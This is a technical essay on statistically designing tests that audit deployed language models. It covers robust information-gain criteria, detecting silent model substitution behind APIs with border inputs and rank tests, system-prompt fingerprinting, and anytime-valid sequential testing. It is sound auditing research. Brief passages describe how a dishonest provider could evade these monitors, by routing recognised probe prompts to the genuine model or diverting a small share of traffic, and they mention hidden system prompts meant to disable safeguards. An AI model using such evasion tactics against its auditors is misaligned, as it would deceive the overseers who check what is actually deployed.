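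The researchers simulated two problems. In the first, the experimenter fitted a straight line and assumed Gaussian noise, but the real noise produced more extreme values. In the second, the experimenter compared success rates in two groups whose counts varied more than assumed. Ordinary Bayesian posteriors were badly overconfident in both, and smaller values of $\alpha$ brought their certainty closer to their accuracy. In the second problem, the typical error of the estimates fell by about a third, from 0.106 with $\alpha = 1$ to 0.071 with $\alpha = 0.115$, then rose slightly when $\alpha$ was smaller still. In the straight-line problem, the typical error fell only from 0.257 to 0.247 when the tests were well chosen, but from 0.68 to 0.46 when they were chosen at random.

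Sibson's measure, like EIG, usually requires noisy nested simulation, so an experimenter who picks the test with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high because of noise. The researchers instead choose the test at random, giving tests with higher estimates a higher probability. In a ten-dimensional version of the straight-line problem, this reduced the average shortfall relative to the best possible test from 0.282 to 0.018.

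None of their accuracy tests used a correct model, but tilting the posterior would slow learning in that case. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the evaluator in the refusal example would need about 20 queries instead of 10 to reach even odds when somebody has altered the prompt.

Tilting also leaves some errors in place. For the simple machine with friction, Sibson's measure is

$$I_\alpha(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\alpha x^2\tau^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

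which is the EIG the engineer would calculate if she assumed more noise, so she would still measure at the largest effort and approach the same wrong efficiency. With $\alpha = 0.056$, the smallest value in the straight-line simulations, the truth would be about four standard deviations away after 100 measurements instead of 17.

### Gibbs EIG and losses that discount outliers

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, go further and replace the likelihood altogether. The experimenter chooses a loss $\ell_\theta(x, y)$, which measures how badly hypothesis $\theta$ fits a response, and a learning rate $\omega$, which sets how strongly the data move her beliefs. The result is the *Gibbs posterior*:

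$$\pi(\theta \mid y, x) \propto p(\theta)\, e^{-\omega \ell_\theta(x, y)}$$

If the loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood and $\omega = 1$, this is Bayes' rule. With the same loss and $\omega$ below 1, it is the tilted posterior. Other losses can discount particular responses. Barlas and colleagues mainly use *weighted score matching*, which compares the slope of the model's log-density with that of the data and gives a response $y$ a weight proportional to

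$$\left(1 + \frac{(y - \gamma)^2}{c^2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the response she currently expects and $c$ sets how quickly the weight falls. The weight enters the loss squared, so a response that is $3c$ from expectation has about a tenth of the influence of one at $\gamma$.

*Gibbs EIG* is the average KL divergence from the Gibbs posterior to the prior, written here for responses in discrete categories:

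$$\mathrm{GEIG}(x) = \sum_y w(y \mid x)\, D\big(\pi(\theta \mid y, x)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big), \qquad w(y \mid x) \propto \sum_\theta p(\theta)\, e^{-\omega \ell_\theta(x, y)}$$

The weights $w$ express how much the experimenter trusts a response, which may differ from how likely she thinks it is. To estimate the average, Barlas and colleagues simulate responses from the assumed model and reweight them. This works poorly when the loss is far from the model. In one check with the likelihood raised to a power $\omega$, the effective number of simulations was 97% of the actual number at $\omega = 0.8$ but only 32% at $\omega = 0.4$.

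They tested the method on each of four problems under three conditions: a correct model, outliers, and the wrong noise. To create outliers, they subtracted a random amount from between 30% and 50% of the responses. The table gives the error in the final predictions.

| Problem | Correct model: EIG, Gibbs | Outliers: EIG, Gibbs | Wrong noise: EIG, Gibbs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitting a line (10 tests) | 0.13, 0.08 | 0.55, 0.48 | 0.16, 0.11 |
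| Drug concentration in blood (5 tests) | 0.11, 0.35 | 0.52, 0.37 | 0.24, 0.20 |
| Consumer preferences (10 tests) | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.21, 0.15 | 0.35, 0.32 |
| Locating two signal sources (30 tests) | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.12, 0.04 | 0.05, 0.05 |

The preference row shows root-mean-square error and a powered likelihood. The other rows show a distance between whole distributions, which is zero when the predicted and actual distributions match.

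Gibbs EIG did better with outliers in all four problems. Its disadvantage is clearest in the drug problem, where the error tripled when the model was correct. In the line problem, it appeared to do better even when the model was correct, probably because Barlas and colleagues deliberately placed the prior far from the truth. Their loss moves beliefs away from a bad prior faster than Bayes' rule does.

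The drug results also depend on the measure. Ordinary EIG had the lower root-mean-square error in all three conditions, for example 1.92 against 3.03 with outliers. Barlas and colleagues give more weight to the distance between distributions, because root-mean-square error penalizes the wide predictions that a cautious method makes. Most of the improvement in that distance came from updating by the Gibbs posterior. With outliers, doing so while still choosing tests by ordinary EIG reduced the distance from 0.52 to 0.40, and choosing them by Gibbs EIG reduced it to 0.37.

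They did not study models with the wrong functional form, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Score matching also requires responses that vary continuously, so an evaluator who records only whether the system refused or complied would have to use a powered likelihood or another loss.

### Tolerating a departure by mistake

Barlas and colleagues judged predictions against data without the outliers, because they regarded outliers as contamination from outside the process they were studying. For an evaluator, an outlier may be the departure the test is meant to find. Grok's remarks about South Africa in answers to unrelated questions would have been outliers in almost any sample of its responses, and so would the stray Thai characters in Claude's English.

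Suppose a system's answers have a documented average score of 80, with a standard deviation of 5, but 10% of requests now reach a faulty server whose answers average 50. The plain average falls to 77, which counts as a departure if the evaluator's tolerance is two points. If she uses weighted score matching with $\gamma = 80$ and $c = 5$, her estimate is about 79.8. The loss is designed to give outliers little weight, so it discounts the faulty server's answers and she concludes that the system matches its documentation.

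Maximin design can work against her when she chooses tests as well as when she interprets them. For $\alpha$ close to 1, Sibson's measure is approximately

$$I_\alpha(x) \approx \mathrm{EIG}(x) - \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}\!\left[\ln \frac{p(\theta \mid y, x)}{p(\theta)}\right]$$

in nats, so it penalizes tests whose information gain varies a lot from one response to another. Item B, the harmful request that the documented system refuses 99% of the time and the altered one 60%, is such a test. About 90% of its EIG comes from seeing the system comply, which the evaluator expects only 5% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.5$, its value falls from 0.112 to 0.044 bits. The request with refusal rates of 70% and 1%, which is about equally informative whichever response she gets, falls only from 0.149 to 0.100 bits. Yet item B has the higher EDI of the two. Where documentation makes confident predictions,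 departures show up as rare, surprising responses, and the criterion discounts tests that rely on them.

### Robust to the judge, sensitive to the claim

Tolerating a wrong model conflicts with detecting departures from it when the tolerated error and the departure look the same in the responses. The evaluator can do both if she separates the claim under test from everything else that affects the data, and allows only the rest to vary. None of the three papers uses this setup, but the calculation is simple when the nuisance parameter is a judge's error rate.

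Suppose the judge misreads between 2% and 8% of responses, equally in both directions, and the evaluator can't pin the rate down further. The documented system refuses 95% of the time and the altered one 75%. The two are hardest to tell apart if the judge's error rate is 8% for the documented system, which then produces "refused" verdicts 87.8% of the time, and 2% for the altered system, which produces them 74% of the time. In that case, if the prompt was altered, each verdict shifts the odds by 0.10 bits on average, compared with 0.19 if the evaluator knew the error rate was 5%. The test can still detect the alteration, but it needs about 31 queries instead of 17 to overcome odds of nine to one against it.

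This approach can change which prompt she sends. Suppose that for a second class of prompts the altered system refuses 80% of the time instead of 75%, but the responses are so clear that the judge misreads at most 1% of them. Both classes provide 0.19 bits per query when the judge's error rate is at the middle of its range. In the hardest case, the second provides 0.16 bits and the first 0.10, so she should choose the second.

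She can treat her tolerance the same way. If any refusal rate from 92% to 98% counts as documented, she compares 75% with 92% instead of 95%. An error-free verdict then provides 0.19 bits instead of 0.32, but harmless variation between servers is less likely to cause a false alarm.

The method fails if the nuisance can produce the same results as the departure. If the judge's error rate could be anything from 0 to 22%, a documented system with a bad judge would produce the same verdicts as an altered system with a perfect one, and she could not tell them apart with any number of queries unless she measured the judge's errors separately.

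Losses that discount outliers can also be useful if she examines what they discount. In the example of the faulty server, the robust estimate of 79.8 describes the healthy servers well. If the documentation is correct and scores are normally distributed, she should expect 0.3 scores below 65 in a sample of 200, but with a tenth of requests misrouted, she would find about 20. The robust fit keeps the faulty responses from lowering her baseline, and comparing the number of low scores with the number expected under $M_0$ alone reveals the fault.

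### What a budget fixed in advance leaves out

The experimenter has to choose $\alpha$ before seeing any data, and work on maximin design describes this as a subjective choice, much like choosing a prior. How to adjust $\alpha$ as data come in remains an open problem. Barlas and colleagues likewise have no method for choosing the learning rate before there are data. This is especially awkward for an evaluator, because the budget describes how far reality may be from her assumed model, which is partly what she is trying to find out.

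A larger budget isn't a safe choice either. In the refusal example, a budget of just 0.020 bits per query allows a refusal rate of 94% under both hypotheses, which makes the prompt worthless. A system that refuses 88% of the time under either hypothesis is 0.057 bits away from her assumed model. Any budget wide enough to cover that departure therefore gives the prompt a worst-case value of zero, so the criterion gives her no reason to send it. The distance also adds up across queries. A total budget of one bit for a whole series of tests would cover such a system for about 18 queries, after which the guarantee would lapse.

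A larger budget also never gives value to a test on which all the hypotheses agree. Such a test has an ordinary EIG of zero, and robust EIG and Sibson's measure are never higher than ordinary EIG, so both stay at zero at any budget. Gibbs EIG is also zero, because the loss is the same for each hypothesis. Item C, the everyday question on which $M_0$ and $M_1$ agree, therefore has a value of zero under all three criteria, even if the deployed system goes off topic half the time.

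Some departures exceed any finite KL budget. If the documented sampling settings rule out a token, $M_0$ gives it a probability of zero. A system that emits that token once in a million responses then has infinite KL divergence from $M_0$, although a user might never notice the difference.

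## Choosing prompts that reveal a change in a deployed language model

Researchers who audit language models behind APIs mostly test whether a model's responses come from the same distribution as responses from a reference. This test doesn't require a list of alternative hypotheses, so it avoids the problem of an incomplete list. The best prompts are then the ones whose responses change most when the model changes in a way that nobody has described in advance.

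Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat detecting a change as a two-sample test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a copy of the reference weights, or to the same API on two dates. Long responses almost never repeat word for word, so she counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. If responses agree at more positions within each sample than between the samples, the two systems probably differ.

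Gao and colleagues used 25 random passages from Wikipedia as prompts, each to be continued for up to 50 tokens. With an average of 10 responses per prompt, their test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. They also briefly trained a model on computer code, and could detect this from its Wikipedia continuations more than half the time. Training on one subject evidently affects responses on others, so an evaluator can look for a change with prompts unrelated to it.

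"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests from summer 2024 of 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model) offering four Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave different output distributions from the weights Meta had released, and some were further from Meta's weights than a different language model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar, which is cheap for a single check but not for one that runs every hour. The prompts came from whatever task the user cared about, and nobody had picked them for their sensitivity to changes in the model. Since then, some researchers have looked for more sensitive prompts, and others have worked on tests that dishonest providers can't easily evade and honest ones don't fail by accident.

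### Signal and noise in a single token

Chauvin and colleagues reduce the response to its first token. Suppose the weights change by a small amount $\epsilon$ in a direction $h$, which lists the relative change in each weight. Let $J$ be the *Jacobian*, the matrix of slopes that says how fast each token's probability changes with each weight, and let $F$ be the covariance matrix of a single random draw from those probabilities. They prove that for small changes and many queries, the power of the best possible test depends on the prompt only through a signal-to-noise ratio:

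$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = h^{T} J^{T} F^{-1} J\, h$$

The Jacobian determines how far the change moves the probabilities, which is the signal, and $F$ describes the sampling noise. The inverse of $F$ is the Fisher information of the token distribution, so the whole expression is the Fisher information about the size of the change. A tester who knows $h$ needs about $6.2/(\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{SNR}^2)$ queries to detect the change 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate.

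An outsider can't see the Jacobian, but she can often set the temperature, $\tau$. A language model gives each token a score called a *logit*, and the software divides the logits by $\tau$ before converting them into probabilities. Suppose only two tokens have a realistic chance and their logits differ by $g$. The leading token then has probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/\tau}}$$

As the gap $g$ widens, $p$ rises at a rate of $p(1-p)/\tau$. A single draw has variance $p(1-p)$. Dividing the squared slope by the variance gives the squared signal-to-noise ratio per unit change in the gap:

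$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\tau^2}$$

This is the formula for an item's information in an adaptive exam, with a discrimination of $1/\tau$.

| Gap between the top two logits | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau = 0.01$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (a tie) | 0.25 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.005 | effectively 0 |

At a temperature of 1, the choice of prompt hardly matters. At 0.1, a tied prompt (one with a gap of 0) is about 5,500 times as informative as one with a gap of 1. To detect a change that shifts the gap by 0.05 at a temperature of 0.1, the tester needs about 100 queries with a tied prompt, but over 500,000 with a prompt that has a gap of 1. At a temperature of 1, the same tied prompt requires about 10,000 queries.

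Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit if two or more tokens tie for the highest logit and falls to zero if one token leads. They call this a phase transition and the tied prompts *border inputs*. The ratio grows this way for almost every direction of change. An exception would be a change that raised the tied logits by exactly the same amount. Lowering the temperature also makes near-ties less useful, as the table shows, so a tester who uses a very low temperature needs prompts very close to a tie.

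### Finding border inputs and watching them

Exact ties between real numbers should almost never happen, but rounding produces them in practice. Even at a temperature of zero, where the software takes the token with the highest logit, a tester can get different answers to the same prompt because rounding can vary from run to run.

Chauvin and colleagues built a two-stage method on this, called B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking). In the first stage, the tester sends many single-token prompts, each three times at temperature zero, and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Three tries reveal a true two-way tie 75% of the time. She picks five of these border inputs and samples each 50 times to record how often each token appears. In the second stage, which she can repeat as often as she likes, she sends each of the five prompts three more times and compares the answers with the record.

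In theory, a tester could raise an alarm whenever a token appeared in one set of answers and not the other. With only three new answers per prompt, this rule would cause too many false alarms. A prompt with an unchanged tie between two tokens gives the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, so at least one of five such prompts would do so in 76% of checks. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead averaged a measure of distance between the old and new answers over the five prompts. All five prompts each give three identical answers by chance in only about one in 1,000 checks, but this would still happen about nine times a year for someone who checks every hour, so repeated checks need their own control of false alarms.

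They first tried B3IT on nine open models with up to 9 billion weights, which they had altered by further training, deleting weights or adding noise. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a changed model scores higher on the test than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. B3IT reached 0.90 at a cost equivalent to $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing method that used only text, a zero-temperature version of Gao and colleagues' test, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. When the change was a single step of further training, B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87.

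They then looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints serving 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints using 1,000 prompts each, and on 78% using 2,000 prompts and extra queries for models that reason before answering. They also monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list for 23 days, and eight showed a lasting change. Hourly checks would cost $0.52 per endpoint per year. Together AI's changelog directly confirmed one of the eight changes, showing that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one. The other seven changes may be real, but nobody outside the companies knows what happened.

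The 131 endpoints were all cheap, with an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens, so the 78% figure may not apply to the most capable models. On two endpoints, the provider hid the model's reasoning, so the first token could not be observed. Some services also ignore the requested temperature, as 6 of 36 endpoints did in a separate audit of two newer models. Border inputs lose most of their advantage on such services, because the provider may be sampling at a temperature near 1.

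### How the signal-to-noise ratio relates to EIG

Chauvin and colleagues don't calculate expected information gain, but for small changes it follows from their ratio. Let $w$ be the tester's prior probability that the system has changed, and let the change add a small amount $\Delta_i$ to the probability $p_i$ of token $i$. Her overall prediction for the token is $p_i + w\Delta_i$. It differs from the unchanged system's prediction by $w\Delta_i$ and from the changed system's by $(1-w)\Delta_i$. For small differences, KL divergence is about half the sum of the squared differences, each divided by $p_i$. Weighting the two divergences by their prior probabilities gives, in nats,

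$$\mathrm{EIG} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-w)w^2 + w(1-w)^2\big]\sum_i \frac{\Delta_i^2}{p_i} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w(1-w)\,\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$$

The prior $w$ multiplies every prompt's value by the same factor, so if she knows which small change to expect, EIG about "changed or not" ranks prompts in the same order as the signal-to-noise ratio. For a tied prompt at a temperature of 0.1, with a shift of 0.05 in the gap and a prior of 10%, the approximation gives 0.0041 bits per query, and the exact value is 0.0039.

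But she rarely knows the direction of the change. If the change is equally likely to favour either of two tied tokens, a single query has an EIG of zero, however sensitive the prompt. Only repeated queries are informative, as with the vague alternative hypothesis earlier. The table shows the total EIG in bits, again with a prior of 10%. In the last column, the change is large enough that the system always gives one of the two tokens, but she doesn't know which.

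| Queries of the tied prompt | Small shift, known direction | Small shift, unknown direction | Collapse to one unknown token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0002 | 0.093 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0007 | 0.180 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.008 | 0.456 |

If a tester knows the direction of the change, the expected information gain at first grows in proportion to the number of queries, $n$, but if she doesn't, it grows with the number of pairs of answers she can compare, $n(n-1)/2$. If the model has collapsed completely to one token, a tester who didn't know the direction learns that token from the first answer, so she is only one query behind a tester who knew which token to expect.

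An evaluator who picks one query at a time by EIG would therefore never start on a border input if any other prompt had a positive value. Greedy selection had the same weakness earlier, when two prompts were useless separately but decisive together. Here she can avoid it by treating three copies of a prompt as a single test, which doesn't require planning far ahead. If a change would collapse the tie, that test is worth 0.18 bits. This is more than a single query of item B, the harmful request from the earlier example, but it takes three queries. B3IT's detection stage already sends its prompts in groups of three.

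Chauvin and colleagues also found that 5 prompts with 10 answers each worked better than one prompt with 50 answers. Any one prompt may happen to be insensitive to a particular change, so there is reason to spread queries over several prompts once each has enough repeats.

### Ordinary prompts and dishonest providers

A provider that wanted to cheat could recognise the repeated one-token prompt and send it to the genuine model. A provider that diverted only a tenth of its traffic to a cheaper model might avoid detection without doing this, because on average only 1.5 of the 15 answers in a B3IT check would come from the cheaper model, and the rest would still look like ties.

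In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore use prompts from real conversations and send each one to the API only once. The auditor also draws 100 responses to every prompt from her own copy of the reference weights. She scores each response by how far down its tokens tend to fall in the reference model's list of likely next tokens, then ranks the API's response among her 100. Over many prompts, these ranks spread evenly if the API serves the same model, so if they bunch up, the models differ.

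With 100 prompts, this test usually had more power than Gao and colleagues' test. Zhu and colleagues averaged its power over every share of diverted traffic, from none to all. The average was high, between 0.86 and 0.90, for hidden system prompts meant to disable a model's safeguards, and between 0.39 and 0.64 for models compressed to 4 bits per weight. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral it was only 0.049, about the same as the 5% false-alarm rate. An 8-bit version may behave so much like the original that few users would mind, but an evaluator couldn't use this test to verify an advertised precision.

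The test also takes a single configuration as its reference. Honest providers choose their own sampling cutoffs, repetition penalties and default system prompts, often without documenting them. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore test the endpoint against 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the advertised model. They reason that a legitimate configuration makes all the responses somewhat more or less probable under the advertised model, whereas a provider who diverts some requests adds a few very improbable responses.

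The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts once each and calculates how unlikely each response is under the advertised model, in standard deviations from what is typical of that model's responses. She adjusts a single temperature until the scores average about zero, which corrects for most of the difference in settings. Then she counts the responses that still score above 3. To set a threshold for this count, she simulates audits of the advertised model under each configuration, finds the count that only 5% of the audits exceed for each one, and uses the highest of these counts.

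Mei and colleagues' method flagged each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When a provider diverted 10% of requests to another model, the method detected the diversion with a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. Under the same tolerance for honest variation, Gao and colleagues' test and the rank test had no power on short responses in the main comparisons. Allowing for honest variation therefore makes these older tests much less sensitive, and their published power figures rest on the assumption that the auditor knows the provider's settings.

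The hardest substitute to detect was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the same size as the advertised Qwen3.8-27B. When its responses were long and came from the developer's own platform with default sampling, the test's power was never above 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them diverted. When they came from another provider, the power was 0.69 with 200 requests and a tenth diverted, so something about how the developer serves the older model must make it harder to detect. Counting surprising responses can't expose a substitute whose responses are likely under the advertised model. Adding more prompts of the ordinary kind wouldn't help, so the auditor would have to look for prompts that the two releases answer differently.

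### Prompts chosen to separate two alternatives

In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) choose prompts for a different purpose, to find out whether one model derives from another. A derived model may have gone through further training or compression, so they want prompts whose answers survive these changes. They start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keep those on which the original model picks the same option in any order and prefers it by a wide margin. The option must also be wrong and unpopular with an unrelated model, because unrelated models often agree on correct answers.

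In one comparison, a related model matched the original's answers on 32 of 40 random questions, and an unrelated model matched on 21. On 40 selected questions, the related model matched on 39 and the unrelated model on 10. If the auditor thinks the model is equally likely to be related or unrelated and treats these shares as probabilities, a random question has an EIG of 0.06 bits about the model's origin and a selected question has 0.47 bits. These estimates are rough because they rely on 40 questions of each kind and one pair of models, but Zhang and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.967 over 770 pairs.

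Their questions are the opposite of border inputs, because a wide margin makes an answer insensitive to small changes. The related model in the example had gone through substantial further training and still kept 39 of the 40 answers. An evaluator would therefore learn almost nothing from these questions about whether a provider had retrained its model. Border inputs would be no better for testing a model's origin, since a descendant breaks the ties in much the same way as an unrelated model.

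Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, rank prompts by how much the responses to them change with the system prompt. Their tester owns a system prompt and suspects that someone has copied it. Before querying the suspected copy, she runs each candidate query three times under her own system prompt and three times under an unrelated one. She converts the responses into vectors that place texts of similar meaning close together, and averages the vectors for each system prompt. She keeps the queries whose two averages differ most. Choosing queries this way raised the AUC by 0.120 on average when the suspected copy ran on a different language model and by 0.045 when it ran on the same one. On 125 held-out general-knowledge questions, the AUC rose from 0.878 to 0.980.

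Like EIG, this ranking favours queries on which two hypotheses predict different responses, but it doesn't subtract the randomness within each hypothesis. If a query asks for a random word, two averages of three responses will differ under any system prompts, including identical ones. The ranking can therefore favour coin-flip prompts, which have low EIG. It also selects some queries whose two averages differed by chance. The detection score subtracts the similarity between those averages, which is low by chance for these queries, so even a suspect that isn't a copy would tend to look like one.

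The method also works poorly for small changes to a system prompt, the kind an evaluator of documentation would most like to catch. In the main tests, the unrelated prompt gave the model a different task, and copies remained recognisable even after a complete rewrite, with an AUC of at least 0.889. When Chen and colleagues added a single sentence asking for a formal academic tone, the AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.547 on a task with short answers but barely changed on general-knowledge questions, from 0.855 to 0.863. An evaluator who sent only general-knowledge questions would probably have missed the added sentence, so she needs to rank prompts by how well they reveal the kind of edit she is worried about.

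None of these six methods chooses prompts by maximizing EIG. Gao et al., Zhu et al. and Mei et al. take ordinary prompts as given. B3IT is mathematically closest, because it looks for prompts with high Fisher information. The other two rank prompts by how well they separate named alternatives. An evaluator who has the reference weights could calculate EIG directly by making a few plausible variants, such as an 8-bit copy, the previous release and a copy with an altered system prompt, and running every candidate prompt through each of them. If she scored several repeats of each prompt together, both border inputs and the questions that separate two releases could score well. The scores would still depend on her list of variants, so she should keep some border inputs even if they scored badly.

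### A detected change and a breach of the documentation

Any of these tests can flag a difference that the documentation doesn't rule out. Zhu and colleagues found that one service left out the space at the start of each response to Mistral prompts. Gao and colleagues' test compares text position by position, so it flagged the service every time. That rate fell to 21% once Zhu and colleagues restored the space. Their own rank test had never flagged the service more than 19% of the time.

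Border inputs are especially sensitive to harmless differences because numerical noise partly causes their answers to vary at temperature zero. In Chauvin and colleagues' data, a border input on one endpoint had only 2.4 times the usual odds of being one on another endpoint serving the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dozens of border inputs on Anthropic's own endpoint and none on Amazon's, after nearly 15,000 requests. An evaluator should therefore compare an endpoint with its own past behavior, not with another provider's endpoint or her own copy of the weights. Even then, the provider might install software that keeps rounding the same regardless of how many requests the server is handling. Every near-tie could then settle on one token, and she would raise an alarm about an update that had made the service more consistent.

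Providers sometimes document the difference a test detects. One provider in Mei and colleagues' audit states that it adds its own system prompt. Their method flagged that endpoint in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones. The endpoint departs from the bare weights, but it may be behaving as its provider describes.

A change detector takes the system's behaviour on the first day as its reference, so it also misses a breach of the specification that was there from the start. Suppose the specification forbids some kind of medical advice and the system gives it every time, beginning with the same word at a probability of 0.9999. No other first word is close to tied with that one, and the response is the same each week, so the detector raises no alarm. To find the breach, the evaluator has to judge the responses against the specification, as in SpecEval.

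Whether anything has changed and whether there is a departure are different targets for EIG. If a harmless update and a departure would break a tie equally often, the border input has no EIG about which of the two has happened. As an invented example, suppose that over 100 weeks a service has a harmless update in 20 weeks and a departure begins in one, and that a detector raises an alarm in 90% of the weeks with either kind of change and in 1% of the others. An alarm then raises the probability of a departure only from 1% to about 5%. But if the evaluator ran her expensive tests against the specification only in weeks with an alarm, she would run them in about 20 weeks out of 100 and still be testing in 90% of the weeks when a departure began.

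## Valid conclusions from tests chosen as results come in

Expected information gain (EIG) helps an evaluator choose each prompt in light of earlier responses. Whether the responses she has when she stops justify announcing that the documentation is wrong is a separate question, and the answer depends on how she analyses them.

### When the choice of tests drops out

Let $h_{i-1}$ be everything the evaluator has seen before test $i$, and let $q(x_i \mid h_{i-1})$ be the probability that her selection rule picks prompt $x_i$ at that point. If hypothesis $\theta$ is true, the probability of her whole record of prompts and responses is

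$$\prod_i q(x_i \mid h_{i-1})\; p(y_i \mid \theta, x_i)$$

The selection probabilities don't depend on $\theta$, so they cancel in Bayes' rule. The tester's posterior is therefore the same whether she chose the prompts by EIG, at random or on a hunch, and the same reasoning applies to her decision to stop. In 1992 David MacKay used this argument to dismiss worries about biased selection. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth reply in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) that the principle behind the argument is controversial and that the argument assumes a correct model.

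If her model is wrong, the selection probabilities still cancel, but the posterior is less meaningful because it converges on a value that depends on the mix of prompts she sent. The same is true of the requests about weapons and fraud, and of the straight lines that Sloman and colleagues fitted to curves.

### Averages over chosen prompts

A raw failure count, which requires no model, can misstate how often a system fails for users if the evaluator chooses tests based on earlier results. Suppose 90% of a system's ordinary prompts are easy, with a failure rate of 2%, and 10% are tricky, with a failure rate of 40%. The system fails on 5.8% of ordinary prompts. If the evaluator learns which prompts are tricky and makes them half of her tests, she sees failures 21% of the time.

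She can correct it by weighting each result by that kind of prompt's share of ordinary use, divided by its share of the prompts she sent. Here the weights are 1.8 for easy prompts and 0.2 for tricky ones, which brings the average back to 5.8%. With 200 prompts, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for 200 prompts drawn at random, so choosing the prompts has made the estimate more precise. But if 95% of her prompts had been tricky, each easy one would have a weight of 18, and the standard error would be 4.0 points.

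Farquhar and colleagues work out the weights for the more usual case, in which the tester picks $M$ prompts one at a time from a pool of $N$ and never repeats one. If she picked the $m$-th prompt with probability $q_m$, its weight is

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

All the weights equal 1 if the evaluator picks prompts at random or tests the whole pool. The weighted average is unbiased as long as every prompt still in the pool has some chance of being picked next. Always sending the prompt with the highest EIG violates this condition, because no other prompt can be picked. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning the EIG scores into selection probabilities, or picking at random a fixed share of the time.

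The randomly picked tests then carry most of the weight in the estimate. Suppose the evaluator plans 100 tests from a pool of 1,000, picking at random one time in five and otherwise taking the top-scoring prompt. On her first test, the top-scoring prompt has a weight of 0.10 and any other prompt a weight of 4.6, so the random picks carry about 92% of the expected weight. Her other tests may distinguish hypotheses very well, but they add little to an estimate of ordinary behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the ideal for such an estimate is to pick prompts with probability proportional to how badly the system does on them, which she can only guess.

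In an informal survey of 15 well-cited papers on active learning for images, they found two that mentioned the bias and none that corrected it. The omission may do little harm in that setting. When they trained neural networks on actively chosen data, correcting the bias made the networks slightly worse, because the bias had been offsetting overfitting. But they expect the correction to help when estimating the performance of a finished model, which is the evaluator's task.

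### Evidence that allows early stopping

For many documented claims, a tester needs to decide whether the claim is true rather than estimate a quantity. A conventional significance test assumes that she fixed the number of observations beforehand. If she instead checks the p-value after every response and stops only when it falls below the significance threshold, she will eventually reject the claim even if it is true.

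An *e-process* removes this problem. It is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1, never goes below zero and has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the tester stops, provided the hypothesis under test is true. *Ville's inequality* then limits how often it can mislead her:

$$P(\text{the e-process ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha$$

The tests can be thought of as a gambler's bets against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or worse, so a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however she chooses her bets and whenever she stops.

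Suppose the documentation claims an accuracy of at least 85% on some kind of question, and the evaluator suspects 70%. Her measure of evidence against the claim starts at 1. After each answer, she multiplies it by the probability of that result at 70% accuracy divided by its probability at 85%. A wrong answer multiplies it by 0.30/0.15 = 2, and a right one by 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. If the true accuracy is 85%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × (0.30/0.15) + 0.85 × (0.70/0.85) = 1. If the accuracy is higher, the average is below 1. She rejects the claim if the evidence reaches 20, and the probability of rejecting a true claim this way is at most 5%.

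| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| Evidence | 0.82 | 1.65 | 3.29 | 2.71 | 5.43 | 10.9 | 8.94 | 17.9 | 35.7 |

In this invented run she can stop after nine questions. She could also have continued when the product was 17.9, even if she hadn't planned to, whereas doing so would invalidate a conventional test. She does have to multiply in every answer, including the uninformative ones. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that this test is the same as Abraham Wald's sequential test of 1945 without the lower boundary at which Wald would have accepted the claim.

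With two simple hypotheses, the running product is also the factor by which Bayes' rule multiplies the evaluator's prior odds. An evaluator who starts with a 10% probability that the suspicion is true would reach only 69% when the product reaches 20. The threshold limits false alarms, but a sceptic may reasonably want more evidence before believing the accusation.

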